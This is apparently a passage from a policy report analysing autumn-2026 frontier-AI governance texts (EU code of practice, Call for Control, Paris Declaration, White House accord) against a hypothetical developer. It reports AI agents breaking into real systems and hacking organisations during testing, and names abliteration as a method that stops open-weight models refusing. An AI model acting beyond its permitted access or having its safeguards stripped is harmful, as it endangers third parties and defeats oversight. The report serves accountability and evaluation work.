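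Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents. The AI Office was still analysing their first answers when it sent both companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were responsible and which cases had affected Europe. According to ECO's Portuguese report *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she admitted that the Office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. A company in that position may not know that a five-day deadline has begun, which makes the deadline less useful.

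Virkkunen also said that the AI Act requires the use of external experts to test very capable models. The evaluation clause of Article 55 does not mention external experts, so she seems to interpret the law as including the code's rule. If the Commission formally adopts that position, Meta would gain little by refusing to sign. She said formal investigations were possible but requests for information always come first, so it is too early to judge how strictly the Commission will enforce the testing rules.

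### Burden, rigidity and secrecy

When the code came out, Andrews noted for IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that companies had long complained that European digital rules are too burdensome. The European think tank interface called external evaluation the most contentious measure of the drafting process and defended it against growing industry opposition, arguing that it protects citizens and could help European innovation. The final text exempts models that are no more dangerous than a properly assessed one and allows small companies to write shorter reports. A month of outside testing is probably a modest expense for a company that can afford a training run above 10²⁵ operations. A month's delay could cost it much more if a competitor releases first, although testers can do some of their work while the company finishes the model.

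The safety chapter lists question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies only as examples, and it welcomes alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety. This weakens a second objection, that the EU has fixed its tests before the science is ready. The objection applies more strongly to the computing threshold, because better training methods could produce a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

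The code's secrecy is harder to defend, because outsiders have to trust the AI Office as well as the company. A company gives the AI Office its fullest account of a model's dangers, but it may remove commercially sensitive material from the public summary and need not publish one at all for a similarly safe model. Some of this secrecy is justified, since random samples from a biological weapons test could be dangerous. A regulator with the complete report is also better placed to find mistakes than a reader of a polished answer to the Hiroshima questionnaire. The Office could reduce how much outsiders must take on trust by publishing how many reports it received, how many lacked an external evaluation and how often it asked for more evidence, none of which would help an attacker.

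### American state laws

Some American states have also begun to turn voluntary practices into law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but they still decide much of what they promise in it. The Illinois bill SB 315 includes a yearly independent audit. This is stricter than the EU code, which lets companies review their own frameworks each year and requires outside assurance only "as appropriate". A single document may serve several regulators, and METR (2025) has published an example framework that draws on both the EU code and SB 53.

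### The example developer in the European market

If the example developer trains its model with more than 10²⁵ operations, signs the code and releases the model in Europe after one automated test the day before, it has broken the code in several ways. It has tested for only one of the four listed dangers, made no serious attempt at elicitation and used no outside evaluator. It cannot excuse the lack of an evaluator by saying it couldn't find one, because it never looked. Its one-sentence public statement also does not replace a report to the AI Office.

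Refusing to sign the code would not exempt the company from Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires adversarial testing. A knowledge quiz does not meet that requirement. With a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the company could be fined up to €60 million.

If the company were more careful, it would look for an exemption. If it had released a similar model in early 2025, it could call that its reference model, run light benchmarks for all four dangers and skip the outside evaluators. This would be reasonable if the new model were no more capable and the old one were safe. But nobody may have properly assessed the old model, and the company would be the first to decide whether that was a reason to doubt the old model's safety. The AI Office might not see the company's argument until the day the new model went on sale.

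## The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration of autumn 2026

In summer 2026, AI models under test repeatedly got into real computer systems. The incidents affected OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta also revealed that its models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of that above 10 per cent.

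These warnings alarmed the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. He argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. On 21 September he and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations in New York. Seven weeks later, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security.

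### What the Call requests

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is less than a page long. The leaders want companies to develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN member states to explore creating an international institution.

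This is the first declaration in the series to describe testing as "mandatory", but it is unclear who would make it so. The leaders address the request to companies, which, taken literally, means that each developer should impose the testing on itself. The Seoul signatories already do this in their safety frameworks, with mixed results. If the leaders meant a legal duty, they should have addressed the request to governments.

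It is also unclear whether "mandatory pre-deployment" describes the independent evaluation as well as the testing. The grammar allows a strict reading, in which outsiders have to examine a model before release, and a looser one, in which a company could run its own tests first and invite outsiders a month after launch. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported the strict version, which is probably what the leaders wanted.

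The leaders were more careful about access. They want qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks", so the amount of access depends on what the assessment requires. An evaluator who sees only the public version of a model cannot tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. The evaluator can report that this access was insufficient, and a company would find it hard to contradict the evaluator who had to do the assessment. If the leaders had written "appropriate access", a company could easily have defended almost any arrangement. But the leaders did not settle who counts as qualified, or who decides when a company and an evaluator disagree.

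In the Call, the leaders also did not define frontier models, list the capabilities to test for, recommend a method or set a minimum testing period.

The request also does not quite fit the summer incidents that prompted it. They happened during testing, so a duty to test models before release would not by itself have prevented them, and more tests could give models more opportunities to break out. Preventing such incidents requires rules on how to run dangerous tests safely, and the Call contains none.

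### An institution that meets when models cross a line

The leaders' most ambitious idea is an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's agreements with states let its inspectors check that those states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

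The text proposes less than the nuclear comparison suggests. UN members would only "explore creating" the institution, which could "enable" verification without carrying it out, for example by publishing methods for national institutes to use. Verification would also be harder than in the nuclear case in one respect, because inspectors can weigh uranium, but a model's measured ability depends on how well testers elicit it.

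Before states can meet about a crossed threshold, someone has to define it, test the model against it and report the result. The Call assigns none of these tasks. Suppose the threshold is expert-level help with a pandemic virus, and a company's internal test in March shows a new model has reached it. If the company has no duty to report this, governments may not learn of it until the model is on sale in May. If the company reports it but a government institute gets a lower score with a different method, states will have to agree which score counts before they can decide whether to meet. They have not yet agreed on any thresholds, although ministers said in Seoul that they would work on proposals.

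The leaders also did not specify what states would do at the meeting, which may be an advantage. A government that would never let an international body block a release might agree to attend a discussion about one. States could also set the threshold fairly low, since a false alarm would take up a few days of some diplomats' time without causing any company to lose a product.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea in almost the same words as the Call. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), he also welcomed a new brief on loss of human control from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel. But the Call does not itself create a UN agency, a technical threshold or a global testing regime, as Hindustan Times (2026) noted. Governments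 would still have to negotiate all three.

### Supporters and critics of the Call

Twenty-two leaders and ministers from the European Commission and twenty countries endorsed the Call at its launch. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both endorsed it.

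The Call stayed open to other leaders. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Declaration in November. The Declaration lists the Call among the efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation but does not endorse its requests.

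The absence of the American and Chinese governments matters most, since the leading frontier developers are in those two countries. The signatories still have some influence over those developers. The European Commission, whose president signed, can already enforce the AI Act against any company that offers its models in Europe.

The basic argument for the Call is that the risks of AI cross borders, so effective safeguards will need international cooperation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote this when he explained why his country had joined.

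Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders had misunderstood the problem. In his view, governments are losing control of the companies, not of a technology. He told journalists that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. He said the EU and the American government could instead enforce existing European legislation and laws against hacking, and make developers liable. He expected the recklessness to end quickly if executives faced prison or companies faced fines in the billions.

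Spielkamp is right that enforcement need not wait for a treaty. But a hacking law applies only after a break-in, and it does not specify how a company should test whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. Governments can also enforce laws and pursue a treaty at the same time. The Commission had sent its first formal requests to AI companies four weeks before its president signed the Call.

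### Who signed in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty people on 9 November, some by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), based on the French presidency's communiqué, lists national leaders, officials from the UN and the OECD, executives of seven companies, and researchers including Yoshua Bengio. The American treasury secretary also took part, although his government did not sign.

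The Paris Declaration has more than one official list of signatories. The table compares Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy, with the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

| | Dutch page, 10 November | Canadian page, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | The same without Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
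| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn | The same plus Sakana AI |
| Civil society | None listed | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |

Press counts differ accordingly, with BetaKit giving the Canadian figures of six countries and ten companies and Global News including Japan. The three extra governments probably joined late, since the Canadian page carries a notice that the list is still changing. Late joining would not explain why the Dutch page omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer.

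The official Dutch and Canadian texts also differ slightly. In a sentence on where the participants want urgent results, only the Dutch copy includes "verification". None of the declaration's promises depends on that sentence.

The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, and xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on either list. Germany and the European Commission had endorsed the Call but are not on the Paris lists. The companies that signed include OpenAI and Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Not all of the companies build the kind of models the declaration is mainly about. Synthesia makes video avatars, and Black Forest Labs is best known for image generators.

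The French presidency presented the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. In Seoul and New Delhi, companies had made promises about testing, but in separate texts from those of the governments. In Paris both groups signed the same document, and because much of it uses "we", it is sometimes hard to tell which group has promised what.

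### The common framework and the repository

Policymakers, researchers and developers are "committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus particularly on cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Common standards, tools and methods would support it.

This is firmer than the G7 chair's statement of October, which reported only that ministers had discussed such methods. Four G7 governments have now made a commitment, but it has no deadline and does not assign anyone to write the framework. The signatories recognise that the International Network can help make methods and results more comparable, but they do not give it a mandate to do so.

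The framework's content is just as undecided. If it is only a shared list of dangers and headings, companies could comply by rearranging documents they already have. It could also specify minimum elicitation, which version of a model testers receive and how many days they have with it, and those details would answer several of the eight specification questions. The promise to build on "existing frameworks" is compatible with either.

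The signatories also "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. Global News suggested that this could provide clearer information than the cryptic warnings AI companies often issue about their own models.

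The main weakness is the word "non-sensitive", which the signatories did not define. Suppose a developer runs ten evaluations of a new model. In nine, the model is no help with the dangerous task, but in the tenth it gives novices substantial help with a pathogen. The developer can safely publish the nine results and has a defensible reason to withhold the tenth, so a reader of the repository would see only the reassuring results.

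The more alarming a finding is, the more likely it is to be withheld as sensitive, so the repository could make models look safer than they are even if every company acts in good faith. The standard format could correct for this by requiring an entry for every evaluation that lists the date, the testers, the time they had, and either the result or the word "withheld". Readers would then know which results were missing and could ask about them, without learning, for example, how to make a pathogen.

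A standard format makes results comparable only if it records how testers produced them. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ widely, yet METR could report any of them as the model's "time horizon".

### Two clauses on independent evaluation

The declaration's part on responsibility contains both its strictest and its loosest sentence about evaluation. In the strictest, the signatories jointly promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" set or recognised by the responsible national authorities. Those authorities are to oversee compliance, which must include "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation".

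A few lines later, in their own commitments, the developers promise to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Taken separately, the joint clause implies that independent evaluation will take place, while the developers' clause implies that it will take place when a company sees fit.

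The two clauses can be reconciled if the joint clause sets the rule and the developers' clause describes the companies' share of the work. A national authority would then decide whether its standard requires outside evaluation. If it does, supporting the evaluation is appropriate by definition, and the company would have discretion only over further requests, such as one from a university that wants to study the model. The declaration supports this reading by making each actor responsible "based on their role".

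A company's lawyer could argue the opposite, because lawyers often read a specific provision as limiting a general one, and the clause about developers is the more specific. Independent evaluation would then mean only the evaluation that developers agree to support. The repetition of "appropriate" supports this argument a little. One use was enough to give companies discretion, so whoever added another presumably wanted to secure that discretion.

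Giving priority to the joint clause makes more sense, because otherwise the word "strict" would have no effect. But "strict compliance" requires a standard, so a developer's obligations depend on where it operates.

In Europe, the AI Act and the code of practice supply the standard. The AI Office is not strictly a national authority, but the signatories probably did not mean to exclude it. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, which normally requires independent evaluators. For these companies, outside evaluation is already among the "existing practices and arrangements", so that phrase makes it harder for them to refuse such evaluation, even though it seems to protect developers.

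In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the companies may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. This is better access than most outsiders get. Microsoft, the only one of the three companies that signed in Paris, could fairly cite its agreement as an existing arrangement.

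The White House was also preparing a framework for vetting frontier models before release, but in August it had no plans to publish the framework, and only a select group of companies would know the details (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). If American authorities recognise that framework as their standard, outsiders could not check a company's promise to comply strictly with it.

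In a country with no standard for frontier models, there is nothing to comply with. A government could also "recognise" a weak industry standard, or even a company's own safety framework. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Nine governments could therefore each recognise a different standard without breaking the declaration.

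In such countries, what happens depends on the developers' clause. "Proportionate to the risk" is then as circular as it would have been at Bletchley, since only testing shows how great the risk is. Under that wording, however, a company that has publicly called its own model dangerous cannot easily claim that the risk is too small for an outside evaluation.

Readers of the French communiqué might have missed this. ABC Color's account of the communiqué omits both qualifiers and reports only that developers commit to making evaluation by qualified independent experts possible. BetaKit more accurately wrote that the companies would permit "some independent testing".

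### Disclosure, shutdowns and incidents

The developers left "appropriate" out of some of their other promises. For example, they commit without qualification to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The commitment sets no deadline, so a company could publish this information weeks after a release, as several did in 2025. The word "known" is also a problem, because a company that tests less knows about fewer risks and has less to disclose.

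Developers also promise "fail-safe mechanisms" to restrict, pause or shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This promise addresses the summer's incidents more directly than pre-deployment testing does, because the agents went wrong while still in the companies' possession. However, the declaration does not specify when a company must use these mechanisms.

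A developer cannot shut down a model that other people have downloaded. For such open-weight models, the companies only acknowledge the risk that users will remove the safeguards. One method, "abliteration", alters a model internally so that it stops refusing requests. Testing an open-weight model only with its safeguards on therefore reveals little about the version a criminal would use. The companies did not commit to supporting tests of the version without safeguards, though this would have been a natural commitment.

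Governments make one fairly firm commitment of their own, which is to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This could make the rest of the declaration easier to enforce, because an employee could report that a company had skipped a test or had called a result sensitive only to avoid embarrassment.

The language on incidents is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and of sharing timely information about serious ones. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". In September the leaders had asked UN members to explore creating an institution, but in November the signatories left open whether any mechanism would be useful. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts.

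The Paris text also omits the Call's other distinctive requests: a duty to test before deployment, a promise of "sufficient access" for evaluators, and capability thresholds. The Call probably asked for more largely because its signatories were mostly asking others to act, whereas the Paris signatories included companies that would have had to carry out the requests.

### Can it work without enforcement?

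The French communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had nothing against the statement's content but thought it would never work with "no teeth" and no regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before".

The signatories argue that the problem is international and that nobody can manage it alone. Macron wrote that governments and companies shared a diagnosis and had to act together, and Stubb welcomed the presence of business leaders. They have a point about including companies, which own the models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. A declaration signed only by governments would have let the companies say, as they could after Bletchley, that they had promised nothing.

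The record of earlier promises is more mixed than Martin-Bariteau allows. Most Seoul signatories eventually published a safety framework, but those that did not faced no penalty under the commitments.

His complaint about regulators is more serious, because the declaration depends on them. "Strict compliance" under the oversight of national authorities is possible only if those authorities have standards and staff. He doubts that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, wants actual regulators. If he is right, Canada has signed a commitment it lacks the means to carry out.

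Some of the follow-up came from Britain. At the Paris meeting, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute and planned to make AI a priority of the British G20 presidency in 2027. At the end of November he again called for global cooperation, warning that AI was reaching a "tipping point", according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The United States and China are both G20 members, which would make the G20 a useful forum but may also make it hard for the group to agree on anything as specific as a testing requirement.

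### The White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles

The American government stayed out of both international texts, but on 29 September President Trump signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) named Google, Meta and xAI among the six, so three major developers missing from the Paris lists have made at least some commitments in the United States.

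LaCasse reports that the White House's AI task force and the developers have since agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's commitments. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with third-party evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to set up internal controls and independent committees to review compliance. It is unknown what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

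This is more specific about timing than anything in the Paris Declaration, but not about testing. A company could sign a partnership agreement on 31 December before the evaluator had seen any model. The terms LaCasse describes do not specify which models the evaluator will test, what access it will have or whether anyone will publish the results. The Paris signatories did promise to publish some findings, but gave no date.

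The Dumfries House Principles, launched on 4 December, are the least specific of the autumn's texts. They came out of a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles called in Scotland in September. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The ten principles cover subjects such as human dignity, the environment, fair sharing of benefits and "prudence at the frontier". Developers are to make their models "safe, honest and transparent by design". According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the aim is not "to prescribe a regulatory system".

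The launch statement does not require testing and mentions it only in a comment by John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, who said it was up to engineers to turn the principles into practice by "testing, verifying, and monitoring systems as they evolve". A company could agree with every principle and still not know whether it had to evaluate its models. This is reasonable for a text about values, as long as nobody later cites a signature as evidence that a model is safe.

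### The example developer in autumn 2026

The Call for Control does not bind the example developer. The developer's single automated test took place before deployment, and the developer could call the test mandatory if its own handbook required it. But it could not claim to have had an independent evaluation, and a government that had endorsed the Call could criticise it for that.

If the company had signed the Paris Declaration, its one-sentence announcement would clearly break the promise to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks. Adding a paragraph would fix that, because a company that has run only one test knows of very few risks to disclose. The company would also need a way to shut the model down, which it may already have if it runs the model on its own servers. It could keep the test result out of the shared repository by arguing that anything about weapons is sensitive.

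The company would be in breach for lacking an outside evaluator in a country whose authorities require one. Elsewhere, it could reply that an outside evaluation was not appropriate and that, having never had one, it was following its existing practices.

Under the White House accord, a frontier model developer would need an evaluation partner by the end of December. It could sign a contract with a small consultancy, announce the partnership and schedule the first test for after the model's release.
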